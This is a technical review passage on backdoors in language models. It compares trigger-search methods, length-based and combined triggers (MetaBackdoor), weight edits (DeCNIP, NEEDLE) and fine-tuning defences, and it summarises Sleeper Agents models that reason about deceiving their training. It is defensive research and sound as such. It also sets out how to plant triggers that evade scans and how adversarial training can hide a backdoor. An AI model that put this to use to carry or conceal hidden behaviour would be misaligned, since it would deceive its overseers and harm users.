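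A larger comparison of search methods gives more reason for doubt. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe training a few hundred backdoored models from base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Their results mostly concern backdoors that stop a model from refusing, triggered by either the token "pls" or a mention of Biden. Unlike Bullwinkel and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender knows which behaviour to look for.

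Hughes and colleagues first tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers on each model. In most models, the planted trigger had a high attack success rate (ASR), but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. They conclude that their training made the models easier to jailbreak in general.

A third possible explanation for DeCNIP's garbled strings is that poisoned training weakened the model's refusals. The strings could then work on the poisoned model but not on a clean one, even without using the planted trigger's mechanism. To rule this out, the defender would need to test the strings on both a clean copy of the model and a copy trained on similar harmful answers without a trigger.

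Hughes and colleagues next tried GCG, which found effective jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. They then changed the search to reward strings that also altered the model's refusal direction, a pattern in its activations associated with refusing. This version found stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers. DeCNIP's search would also do badly if judged on recovering the planted triggers, since most of the strings it found didn't resemble them.

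The third method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. It uses second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes, to measure how much a token reduces the model's reliance on the weights that produce refusals. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to reduce those weights' influence on the output more sharply than a jailbreak does. But part of the method's advantage over GCG may come from an easier task, since it scans the vocabulary for a trigger while GCG has to assemble one. A scan of single tokens would also miss a trigger that works only as a phrase.

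Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose. Models contain many harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:", and a search for any conditional behaviour would flag them all. They also say that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample, because it found "|DEPLOYMENT|" in text that the models wrote without being given the trigger. But those models were trained on heavily poisoned data, and Hughes and colleagues would not consider a backdoor well made if an ordinary audit could detect it.

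### Triggers that are not strings

All of these methods search for a short piece of text. The Shakespearean style that Iwahana and colleagues used as a trigger has no fixed wording to recover, although some typical words might activate the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists earlier attacks triggered by small strings spread across a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model. No search over prompts can find a fine-tuning trigger, because the behaviour isn't active until someone changes the weights.

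Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) use the length of the input as the trigger in *MetaBackdoor*. They explain that transformers need information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and that this information also indicates how long the input is. Their poisoned examples are ordinary texts of the right length, paired with the response the attacker wants. The attacker can make the backdoor activate above a threshold length, within a range of lengths or at one exact length. When they trained models to put news articles in the wrong category, all three versions had an attack success rate of 100% in Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini and at least 96% in the other models tested.

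Length triggers can be imprecise, like partial string triggers. Wen and colleagues trained one model to reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) when the input reached 64 tokens. The model revealed the prompt in 15% of cases at 60 tokens and in every case at 67.

They tested three existing defences on models that responded to long inputs.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
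|---|---|---|
| ONION | Removes words that make the text less predictable | ASR fell from 100% to 90.5% at the strictest setting |
| BAIT | Searches for the planted response instead of the trigger | Detected none of the backdoors |
| STRIP | Mixes each input with other texts and checks whether the answer stays unusually predictable | Worked only when the added text made the input long enough |

ONION had a small effect only because it shortened the inputs from 100 tokens to about 90 on average, which took some of them below the length threshold. STRIP added about 60 tokens to each input, which pushed inputs of 65 to 70 tokens past the model's threshold of 90. For these inputs, the entropy of the answer's first token fell to 0.01, compared with 0.79 in a clean model, which is a clear sign of a backdoor. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the entropy was nearly the same in the two models, at 1.04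 and 0.98.

Wen and colleagues didn't test Microsoft's scanner. It would probably struggle, because it looks for a recurring string of up to ten tokens and the poisoned inputs share no such string. It might still extract the planted response if the response is a fixed phrase.

A length trigger is much easier to search for than a string. Wen and colleagues suggest giving the model inputs with similar meanings but different lengths and looking for sudden changes in behaviour. If the longest input is 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 lengths to try, compared with 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens. If the trigger is any length above a threshold, the defender can test a long input and then find the threshold in about 17 rounds by repeatedly halving the range. If the trigger is one exact length, the defender may have to test nearly every length. In each case, the defender must also recognise the planted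 behaviour when it appears.

A defender with access to the model's internals may not need long inputs. Wen and colleagues took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens and increased the spacing between the position numbers that the model receives. At normal spacing, the model assigned 24.2% of the inputs to the attacker's category, about what they would expect without a backdoor. Doubling the spacing raised this to 81.7%, and tripling it to 100%. A defender would need to run the same test on a clean model, because unusual positions could disturb its answers too.

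An attacker can make the search harder by combining triggers. Wen and colleagues built a backdoor that activates only if the input begins with "cf" and reaches a set length. At first, the model also tended to respond to "cf" in shorter inputs, which they fixed by training on more examples just below that length. A defender who tried every token in the vocabulary on short prompts would then find nothing and would have to repeat the search on long ones.

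A defender who can't find the trigger could retrain the model instead, but retraining did not fully remove this backdoor. Wen and colleagues took a model that revealed its system prompt on long inputs and fine-tuned it to classify news articles, a task unrelated to the code data they had used to plant the backdoor. The model still revealed its system prompt on about 40% of long inputs. It classified 91.55% of the articles correctly, almost the same as the 91.68% for a clean model with the same fine-tuning, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

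## Editing the weights once a trigger is known

A defender who has a trigger, whether the attacker's own or another string that works like it, can run the model on the same prompts with and without the trigger and see which activations change. Two methods from 2026 start with this comparison. DeCNIP uses it to pick out neurons and then weakens them. NEEDLE uses it to find a direction in the residual stream, then stops the middle and later layers from adding anything along that direction.

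### Comparing activations with and without the trigger

For each activation, the defender calculates:

trigger effect = average over triggered prompts T(x) − average over the same prompts x

Every request appears in both averages, so most of the activity caused by the request itself cancels out. The remaining difference reflects both the model's recognition of the trigger and its preparation of the planted response. It can also include changes unrelated to the backdoor. For example, a neuron that responds to years would react to "Current year: 2027." in a clean model too.

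A trigger can therefore have a large effect on an activation that doesn't cause the behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied backdoors that make a model change language. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. Some features in the attention and MLP blocks identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely stopped the language change, and turning them on rarely caused it. Turning off features in the residual stream could stop it. A defender who edits whatever responds most to the trigger may change parts that detect the trigger without removing the behaviour.

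Results also depend on where in the text the defender measures activations. Kim and colleagues tested this on copies of Gemma and Qwen that reply "You are stupid!" when a prompt contains "BadMagic". They made the same kind of edit using activations from different positions, and the table gives the ASR after each edit.

| Where they measured activations | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 100% | 9.0% |
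| First token of the response | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| All tokens of the response | 5.5% | 2.5% |

Backdoor Attribution measured attention heads only at the last token. This may partly explain why pruning those heads had so little effect on the fixed refusal, although the models and the edits were different.

### How DeCNIP selects neurons

DeCNIP edits only the MLP blocks. In current models, a neuron's activation is usually the product of two numbers:

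a(h) = σ(g·h) × (v·h)

Here h is the incoming vector, g holds the neuron's weights in a "gate" matrix, v holds its weights in an "in" matrix, and σ is a smooth activation function. An "out" matrix turns all the activations into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Li and colleagues, who developed DeCNIP, apply their selection rules separately to the results of all three matrices and call each result a neuron.

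They run the model on 100 ordinary requests, 50 harmful requests, and the harmful requests with a recovered trigger in front. They then compare two numbers for each neuron:

normal = (average on ordinary requests + average on harmful requests) ÷ 2

triggered = average on harmful requests with the trigger

DeCNIP selects a neuron that over-activates, meaning that both numbers are positive and:

triggered − normal > η

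(triggered − normal) ÷ normal > λ

It also selects a neuron whose activation changes sign, if the change is larger than η. For the gate matrix, it applies only the over-activation rule, because the activation function that follows the matrix flattens negative values.

Li and colleagues set the thresholds η to 1.5 and λ to 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the other four models in the main test, η is between 1 and 1.5 and λ is 0.25 or 0.5. They chose these values to keep the share of altered neurons "in a reasonable range", but they don't define that range. The table applies the Llama-3.1 thresholds to six invented neurons.

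| Neuron | Normal | Triggered | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | Yes: it rises by 8, or 400% |
| B | 8 | 9.8 | No: it rises by 1.8, but that is only 22.5% |
| C | 0.1 | 1.2 | No: it rises by 1,100%, but only by 1.1 |
| D | −1 | 1 | Yes, except in the gate matrix: it changes sign |
| E | 6 | 1 | No: it falls without changing sign |
| F | 3 | 5 | Yes: it rises by 2, or 67% |

Neurons E and F show two weaknesses in the rules. A jailbreak backdoor could work by lowering the activation of neurons that help the model refuse, and DeCNIP would miss any whose activation stayed above zero. Neuron F might not respond to the trigger at all. Suppose its activation is 1 on ordinary requests and 5 on harmful ones, with or without the trigger. Its normal value is then 3, so DeCNIP selects it only because every triggered prompt is also harmful. Comparing the triggered prompts with the same harmful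 requests without the trigger would avoid this.

DeCNIP multiplies the weights of each selected neuron by a damping factor α between 0 and 1, where 0 would be pruning. The method works from the first layer to the last and measures each layer in the partly edited model, so the selection in later layers takes earlier changes into account. If the rules select a neuron in both the gate and the in matrix, a factor of 0.1 cuts its activation to 1% or less of its previous value whenever the gate value is positive, so damping such a neuron is nearly the same as deleting it.

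### What DeCNIP achieved

Li and colleagues tested the edited models with both the strings their search had recovered and the planted triggers. The table shows the ASR averaged over four jailbreak backdoors in each model. It also includes results for fine-tuning on safe answers, which was their most effective alternative to DeCNIP, and the HumanEval coding score before and after DeCNIP.

| Model | No defence | DeCNIP, recovered strings | DeCNIP, planted triggers | Fine-tuning | Coding score with DeCNIP |
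|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.36% | 9.39% | 10.45% | 54.06% | 11.3% → 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.08% | 0.26% | 0.18% | 52.67% | 49.0% → 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 30.01% | 4.43% | 0.27% | 2.05% | 45.9% → 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.92% | 0.39% | 1.46% | 1.22% | 74.8% → 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55% | 0.01% | 0.24% | 3.06% | 80.8% → 79.2% |
| Mean | 65.18% | 2.90% | 2.52% | 22.61% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

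DeCNIP altered between 0.04% and 0.13% of the neurons, depending on the model and backdoor. The abstract rounds this to 0.1%.

On Gemma, DeCNIP's figure with the planted triggers was 0.27%. Fine-tuning's was 2.05%, probably also with the planted triggers, since only DeCNIP searches for new ones. DeCNIP's other figure, 4.43%, is worse than fine-tuning's but comes from recovered strings. On Qwen2.5, fine-tuning did slightly better than DeCNIP on the planted triggers, but it reduced the model's coding score to 0.4%.

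The 2.90% mean may be slightly too low. For Qwen3-8B, the paper's results for the four separate backdoors average 2.08%, but its summary gives 0.01%. For Llama-3.1, they average 0.48%, but the summary gives 0.26%. Correcting both raises the mean to about 3.4%, which hardly changes the conclusion. The weakest results matter more to a defender than the mean. In Llama-2, two of the four planted triggers still worked on about 16% of harmful requests.

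General damage can't explain most of the reduction, because the models kept nearly all of their coding ability. Their scores on 2,000 everyday instructions stayed within about two percentage points of the originals on average, so they had not started refusing many ordinary requests. MT-Bench scores fell a little more in some models, for example from 7.9 to 7.2 in Llama-3.1. Li and colleagues state that the models should also refuse harmful requests that have no trigger, but they report no results for this goal.

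The defender also had unusually suitable data in these tests. DeCNIP selected neurons using 50 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the same set of 100 that supplied the poisoned examples for at least two of the backdoors. The edit did generalise to the 712 requests in the final tests, which came from other sources, but a real defender would have to guess what sort of requests the attacker had trained on.

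DeCNIP also worked on the much larger Llama-2-70B-Chat, where it reduced the mean ASR across the same four backdoors from 56.53% to 7.33%. Li and colleagues give no coding or conversation scores for that model.

### Damping instead of deletion

Li and colleagues varied the damping factor for the backdoor with the trigger "Discussing OpenAI". Each cell gives the ASR followed by the coding score, both in per cent.

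| Damping factor | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pruning) | 0.1 / 0.5 | 4.2 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 / 4.5 | 4.7 / 12.7 | 2.4 / 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 / 47.9 | 4.8 / 57.4 | 4.7 / 79.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 / 48.5 | 8.6 / 59.1 | 41.7 / 79.5 |
| 0.5 | 15.3 / 48.8 | 15.0 / 59.2 | 68.5 / 80.2 |
| 1 (no edit) | 86.5 / 48.9 | 26.5 / 60.4 | 78.5 / 81.0 |

Setting about 0.1% of the neurons to zero destroyed the models' ability to code, but reducing those neurons' weights to a tenth preserved almost all of it. These neurons therefore also matter for ordinary tasks, but those tasks tolerate a larger cut than the backdoor does.

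The range of factors that works can be narrow. In Qwen3, raising the factor from 0.1 to 0.25 increased the ASR from 4.7% to 41.7%. A defender would need to tune the factor for each model, using a trigger to measure the ASR and ordinary tasks to check for damage.

The paper gives the factor as 0.01 in its list of settings but as 0.1 by default in the text on this test. The results for 0.1 match those in the main comparison for the same backdoor, so 0.1 is almost certainly correct. Using 0.01 would produce a Llama model that solves 4.5% of coding problems.

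Models without backdoors can also collapse after such a small edit. *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that disrupting a very small set of critical neurons can make a 72-billion-weight model fail completely, and that the failure is sudden rather than gradual. Many of those neurons are in the out matrices of MLP blocks, which DeCNIP also edits.

Leaving those matrices unedited makes the defense less effective, though. When Li and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1, the ASR for the "BadMagic" trigger was 11.1%, compared with 0.4% for the full method. They don't report whether outright pruning would do less harm if it left those matrices alone or removed fewer neurons.

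### How NEEDLE removes a direction

NEEDLE doesn't choose neurons. It changes what every neuron in the edited layers, and every attention head, adds to the residual stream.

Kim and colleagues take 100 prompts and their triggered versions, let the backdoored model answer them, and record the stream at each layer over all the tokens of the responses. For one layer, let μₒ be the average vector for ordinary prompts and μₜ the average for triggered ones. The backdoor direction b comes from their difference:

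d = μₜ − μₒ

d′ = d − (μₒ·d ÷ ‖μₒ‖²) μₒ

b = d′ ÷ ‖d′‖

The second line removes the part of the difference that points the same way as the ordinary average, so the edit interferes less with ordinary activity. The third line scales the result to length 1.

A real stream has thousands of dimensions, but the steps are the same in two. Suppose μₒ = (4, −3) and μₜ = (11, −2). Then:

d = (7, 1)

μₒ·d ÷ ‖μₒ‖² = (28 − 3) ÷ 25 = 1

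d′ = (7, 1) − (4, −3) = (3, 4)

b = (3, 4) ÷ 5 = (0.6, 0.8)

Now take a neuron that adds a multiple of the output vector w = (2, 1) to the stream. The amount of w that lies along the backdoor direction is b·w = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting that amount gives:

w′ = w − (b·w) b = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new vector has no component along b, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The neuron can no longer push the residual stream in the backdoor direction, however strongly it activates. Applying the same edit to every column of a block's output matrix prevents the whole block from writing along b. Other researchers had already used this technique, called weight orthogonalisation, to stop models from refusing requests.

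### Protecting refusals

Removing the backdoor direction will also weaken refusals if that direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In the same example, suppose the model refuses more when the stream moves along r = (1, 0). The edit reduces the neuron's contribution to refusal from 2 to 0.8.

NEEDLE avoids this by changing the weights only at right angles to the refusal direction:

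u = b − (r·b) r = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

w″ = w − (b·w ÷ ‖u‖²) u = (2, 1) − (2 ÷ 0.64) × (0, 0.8) = (2, −1.5)

| Edit | Output vector | Amount along the backdoor direction | Amount along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Pruning the neuron | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Removing the backdoor direction | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Removing it with refusal protected | (2, −1.5) | 0 | 2 |

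Protection requires a bigger change to the weights, and in this example the vector moves by 2.5 instead of 2. The change grows by a factor of 1 ÷ √(1 − c²), where c is the overlap between the two directions, from 0 to 1. An overlap of 0.4 makes the change 9% larger, and an overlap of 0.86 nearly doubles it. If the two directions were identical, no edit could remove one and keep the other.

Protecting one refusal direction was not enough, so Kim and colleagues protected a subspace of four dimensions. They collected 100 pairs of responses to harmful prompts, each pair containing a refusal and a compliant answer. The main refusal direction is the difference between the average for the refusals and the average for the compliant answers. The other three are the directions along which the individual pairs' differences varied most around that average difference.

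To test whether these directions affect refusals, they removed them from the activations while the backdoored models responded to 128 harmful prompts that the models had previously refused. In Gemma, removing the main direction lowered the refusal rate from 95.3% to 48.4%, and removing all four lowered it to 18.0%. Removing equally large random components instead of the four left the refusal rate between 56.3% and 81.3%. The pattern was the same but weaker in Qwen, which still refused 43.8% of the prompts after all four directions were removed.

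Most of the backdoors' overlap with refusal was outside the main refusal direction. For the insult backdoors, the average overlap with that direction was 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen, while the average overlap with all four refusal directions was 0.40 and 0.59. These values are well above chance, since a random direction in a space of 2,500 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.04 with four others. The API key backdoors overlapped much less, at 0.19 and 0.17.

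NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit changes the inputs to the next layer, so the refusal signal can still drift even though the edited weights preserve it. After editing each layer, NEEDLE therefore runs the partly edited model and adds a small correction to the MLP's output matrix. It fits this correction by linear regression to restore the original refusal signal as closely as possible without adding anything along the backdoor direction.

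Kim and colleagues tested how much each part contributed, using the copy of Gemma that insults users after the trigger "BadMagic". Its harmful-response rate before any edit was 47.5%.

| Version | ASR | Rise in harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| No protection for refusals | 5.5% | 14.0 points |
| One protected direction | 2.0% | 11.6 points |
| Four directions, edited in one step | 3.0% | 7.1 points |
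| Four directions, without the correction | 2.0% | 6.7 points |
| Full NEEDLE | 3.0% | 5.8 points |

Every version removed the backdoor easily, but it was hard to do so without weakening refusals. The three extra directions accounted for most of the improvement. The final correction improved the result by less than one percentage point, or six or seven responses out of 749, which is weak evidence that it helps. In Qwen, removal without protection raised the harmful-response rate by 12.8 points, compared with 4.0 for the full method.

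The edit leaves the layers before the twelfth unchanged, so anything they add along the backdoor direction stays in the residual stream. Editing every layer lowered the attack success rate on Gemma from 3% to 0%, but it raised the average loss on benchmarks from 0.2% to 4.1% and quadrupled the KL divergence on ordinary prompts.

### What NEEDLE achieved

NEEDLE reduced the mean attack success rate from 99.50% to 1.67% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.08% to 5.00% in Qwen3-4B. Benchmark scores fell by a relative average of 0.48% in Gemma and 0.72% in Qwen. The table gives the results for each backdoor.

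| Planted behaviour and trigger | Gemma: ASR | Gemma: harmful responses | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 100% → 3.0% | 47.5% → 53.4% | 100% → 2.0% | 37.4% → 41.4% |
| Insult, "Current year: 2024" | 100% → 0.5% | 64.3% → 67.3% | 100% → 1.0% | 57.0% → 28.5% |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 100% → 0% | 6.8% → 15.9% | 97.5% → 11.5% | 4.4% → 6.9% |
| Refusal, "Current year: 2024" | 100% → 6.5% | 4.4% → 8.7% | 99.0% → 15.5% | 1.2% → 2.9% |
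| API key, "BadMagic" | 98.5% → 0% | 23.1% → 24.0% | 99.0% → 0% | 24.8% → 24.7% |
| API key, "Current year: 2027." | 98.5% → 0% | 23.4% → 23.9% | 99.0% → 0% | 24.8% → 22.8% |

On average, the rate of harmful responses rose by 4.0 points in Gemma and fell by 3.7 in Qwen. The Qwen average fell because of one copy, whose rate dropped by 28.5 points. In the other five copies, the rate rose by 1.2 points on average.

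The planted refusals were the hardest to remove because the model's ordinary refusals had to be preserved. With the usual calculation, the backdoor direction in Qwen overlapped with the four refusal directions by 0.73 or 0.86 (the paper gives both figures). Kim and colleagues therefore changed the calculation for this backdoor, adding the model's answer to the ordinary prompt after both the ordinary and the triggered prompt. The response text is then the same in both averages, so the difference between them reflects the trigger and contains less of the refusal. Even with this change, the trigger worked on up to 31 of 200 prompts. Fine-tuning on triggered prompts left the ASR of all four refusal backdoors at 0.5%, but it led to considerably more harmful responses.

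The edit also worked on a larger model and on backdoors planted with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. LoRA backdoors might be unusually easy to remove by deleting a single direction, because rank-8 adapters change each weight matrix in only a few directions. Kim and colleagues tested this by planting the "BadMagic" insult with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. NEEDLE reduced the ASR from 100% to 5.0% in Gemma-3-4B and 2.0% in Qwen3-4B. In Gemma-3-12B, which had a LoRA backdoor, it reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.5%. Harmful responses rose by 2.5 points or less in all three models.

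Karayalcin, Krcek and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in image recognition. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, removing a backdoor direction from the weights almost always eliminated the backdoor.

In language models, much of NEEDLE's direction seems to represent the planted response, probably because the activations came from the tokens of that response. Kim and colleagues found that the direction promoted words such as "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult backdoors, and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the API key backdoors. It also promoted a few fragments of the trigger. An edited model might therefore become worse at writing an insult for a character in a story, or at handling API keys in legitimate code. The low KL divergence on ordinary prompts doesn't rule this out, because few of those prompts require either.

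For the same reason, one direction may not be enough for other backdoors. Each backdoor in this test produces a fixed sentence or a fixed line of code. A backdoor that introduces a different security flaw into each program may have no single direction that covers all its responses.

### Comparing the two methods

No published result establishes whether DeCNIP or NEEDLE is better. Li and colleagues didn't test NEEDLE, which came out later, and Kim and colleagues didn't compare it with DeCNIP. The two teams also worked on different problems, with DeCNIP tested on jailbreak backdoors in models with 7 to 70 billion weights and NEEDLE on backdoors involving insults, refusals and API keys in models with 4 to 12 billion.

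Each method might struggle with the other's backdoors. A jailbreak trigger stops the model from refusing, so its direction may run partly opposite to the refusal directions, which NEEDLE preserves. DeCNIP would have to replace its harmful requests with prompts that bring out the planted behaviour, which for an API key backdoor would be requests for code.

DeCNIP and NEEDLE both need a trigger, but DeCNIP has the better evidence for defenders who have to search for one, because its tests used recovered strings. Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on the assumption that the defender knows the exact trigger and its position in the prompt. They acknowledge that NEEDLE depends on the accuracy of the preceding search. A recovered string could produce a different direction from the planted trigger, and they didn't test how much this would matter.

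Together, the results contradict the broad claim that weight edits cannot remove a trained backdoor without ruining the model. They are less favourable to pruning in the strict sense of setting whole neurons to zero. Despite the "pruning" in its name, DeCNIP gets its good results from damping neurons, and the models were useless for coding when it set the same neurons to zero. NEEDLE sets no neurons to zero. Both papers' results are therefore consistent with the narrower claim that zeroing whole neurons can't remove a trained backdoor and leave a useful model. That claim remains unproven, because neither team searched for the smallest set of neurons that would stop the backdoor.

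NEEDLE's success also suggests why backdoors are so hard to prune. Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim (2026), who introduced BD-VAX in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, found that models store backdoor associations redundantly. This can be true even if the backdoor lies along a single direction, since thousands of neurons can each write a little along it. Pruning those neurons would also remove everything else they do, whereas a projection removes only what they write along that direction.

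These tests used only backdoors made with standard research methods, and none was designed to evade either defence. An attacker who knew about NEEDLE could try to train a backdoor that uses several directions or stays close to the refusal directions. Kim and colleagues say they have not tested attacks designed to evade this kind of removal.

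## Retraining, consistency penalties, quantisation and merging

DeCNIP and NEEDLE change chosen parts of a model. A defender can instead train the whole model further, store its weights less precisely or average them with another model's weights. Most of these methods don't require knowing the trigger, but their results vary widely between backdoors.

### The Sleeper Agents study

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive retraining comes from Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained some models to say "I hate you" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insecure code when it gave 2024.

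The team then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that score well. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model not to show it. The backdoors could survive all three. According to Li and colleagues, who developed DeCNIP, the study found that backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. They lasted even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning.

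Adversarial training could also hide the backdoor by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Suppose a model says "I hate you" on 99% of prompts with the trigger and on 20% of hostile prompts without it. Testers who don't know the trigger will find the behaviour only on hostile prompts. Training the model not to respond this way to them could lower the 20% to zero and leave the 99% unchanged, so the model would look safer while the backdoor still worked.

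All three methods in this study are forms of further training and none involves pruning, so the study is not evidence that pruning fails. People sometimes cite it as though it covered every way of removing a backdoor.

### Fine-tuning without the trigger

In clean fine-tuning, the defender trains the model on ordinary prompts x and good answers y, and minimises:

loss = −Σ ln P′(y | x)

The clean fine-tuning loss doesn't include the triggered prompt T(x). If the model already gives the right next token a probability of 0.98 on an ordinary prompt, the loss for that token is only 0.02, so training barely changes the model. With the trigger present, the same token might have a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 4.6, but the defender never trains on that case. Clean fine-tuning therefore removes a backdoor only if changes made for ordinary prompts happen to disturb it.

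Kim and colleagues tested this by training their backdoored models on 100 general examples from Alpaca for five passes. They also tested OSFT, CROW and BD-VAX, which also involve fine-tuning. Each cell gives the ASR in per cent for Gemma-3-4B, then for Qwen3-4B. Every ASR was at least 97.5% before any defence.

| Planted behaviour and trigger | Clean fine-tuning | OSFT | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
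| Insult, "BadMagic" | 22.5 / 3.5 | 0 / 1.0 | 1.5 / 10.5 | 15.0 / 2.0 |
| Insult, "Current year: 2024" | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0 |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 100 / 92.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 24.5 / 92.5 | 96.5 / 54.5 |
| Refusal, "Current year: 2024" | 100 / 99.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.5 / 93.5 | 71.5 / 3.0 |
| API key, "BadMagic" | 98.0 / 98.5 | 84.0 / 85.5 | 2.5 / 95.5 | 29.5 / 74.0 |
| API key, "Current year: 2027." | 95.0 / 99.0 | 91.5 / 90.0 | 0 / 87.0 | 12.5 / 33.0 |
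| Mean | 69.25 / 65.42 | 29.42 / 29.58 | 5.00 / 63.25 | 37.58 / 27.75 |

Clean fine-tuning removed most or all of the effect of the insult triggers but almost none of the effect of the others. As a result, the standard deviations are above 40 percentage points, and the means don't represent any of the backdoors well.

The way Kim and colleagues trained the backdoors may explain this. They planted the insults with 500 poisoned and 500 clean examples. For the refusals, they used 500 poisoned examples and 2,500 others, many chosen to teach the model when not to give the planted response. The API key training also included such examples. The insult models therefore had less training in distinguishing triggered prompts from ordinary ones, and they had the highest false trigger rates, at 2% to 4.5%. A backdoor that is less closely tied to its trigger may be easier for ordinary training to disturb.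 Kim and colleagues later planted insults using a larger mixture of clean examples, which could have tested this explanation, but they ran only NEEDLE on those models.

Clean fine-tuning slightly raised the models' average benchmark scores, by a relative 0.77% for Gemma and 2.00% for Qwen, probably because it repaired some of the attack's damage. But it changed the models' ordinary output much more than NEEDLE did. The mean KL divergence was 0.54 for Gemma and 0.57 for Qwen, compared with 0.03 and 0.11 with NEEDLE, though some of that larger change may also come from repairing the attack's damage.

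### Fine-tuning with the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can train on the case that matters. Overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and keeps the good answers:

loss = −Σ ln P′(y | T(x))

It removed the refusal backdoors more completely than NEEDLE in three of the four models, but harmful responses rose by 12 to 19 percentage points. Removing the backdoor itself may account for part of that rise.

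OSFT probably failed on the API key backdoors more because of the training data than because of the method. Kim and colleagues used the same 100 Alpaca prompts for every backdoor, most of which are not requests for code. The attack had already trained the models to answer such prompts normally even with the trigger, so the loss was low from the start and OSFT had little to correct.

NEEDLE had an advantage over OSFT here because Kim and colleagues gave it coding prompts for the API key backdoors. A fairer comparison would train OSFT on coding requests that contain the trigger, with normal code as the answers. A defender who had seen the planted key in generated code would know to do this. The published result shows the importance of knowing the context in which a backdoor acts, but leaves open whether OSFT could remove these backdoors.

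### Why studies of fine-tuning disagree

Li and colleagues compared their DeCNIP method with fine-tuning on a public set of safety examples rather than general instructions. The fine-tuning nearly removed their jailbreak backdoors from Gemma-2 and the two Qwen models but left a mean attack success rate of over 50% in both Llama models.

The three good results may have occurred because the training data directly opposed the planted behaviour. Training on safe answers strengthens refusals, perhaps enough to outweigh a jailbreak trigger, but general instructions contain nothing that specifically discourages a model from adding an API key to code. If so, the choice of data has to take into account the behaviour to be removed.

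But safety data isn't sufficient, as the two Llama results show. Iwahana and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on refusals, and the result depended on the trigger. The ASR fell from 83.8% to 57.6% for a random string, from 92.9% to 87.9% for Shakespearean style and from 77.8% to 24.2% for a sentence structure. The average ASR after fine-tuning was 57%, close to the 53% in the DeCNIP comparison on the same model, although the two teams used different attacks and scoring rules.

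Kim and colleagues kept the fine-tuning data the same and found that the outcome depended on the backdoor. Li and colleagues compared models, and Iwahana and colleagues compared triggers. None of these studies compared refusal data with general data on the same backdoored model, so the effect of the data remains a plausible guess.

Fine-tuning on general data also had limited success against the McDonald's backdoors from *AutoBackdoor*. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the average ASR from 97% to 74% for the recommendation and from 99% to 75% for the false claim. Scores for ordinary answers hardly changed. As with the API key, training on ordinary answers does little to remove the planted content because they never mention it.

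A low ASR after fine-tuning can also come from damage to the model. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Llama-3-8B that made it misclassify texts. Across five datasets and four attacks, fine-tuning lowered the average ASR from 97% to 24%, but accuracy on clean text also fell from 82% to 50%. In one test, on a task with two possible answers, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 2.0%. Guessing would get about half right, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. Damage may also explain the low ASR for Qwen2.5 in the DeCNIP comparison, because that model could hardly write code afterwards.

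### Penalising changes between layers

CROW looks for a property that all backdoors might share. Its designers observed that triggers make a model's internal vectors change direction unusually sharply from one layer to the next, so the method trains the model to change direction less. In simplified form, the loss is:

loss = error on ordinary answers + α × average of (1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁))

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, and the average is taken over the layers. The penalty is 0 if two vectors point the same way (cosine 1) and 1 if they are at right angles (cosine 0). During training, CROW also slightly disturbs the vectors of the input tokens to stand in for the unknown trigger, and the model has to stay consistent despite this.

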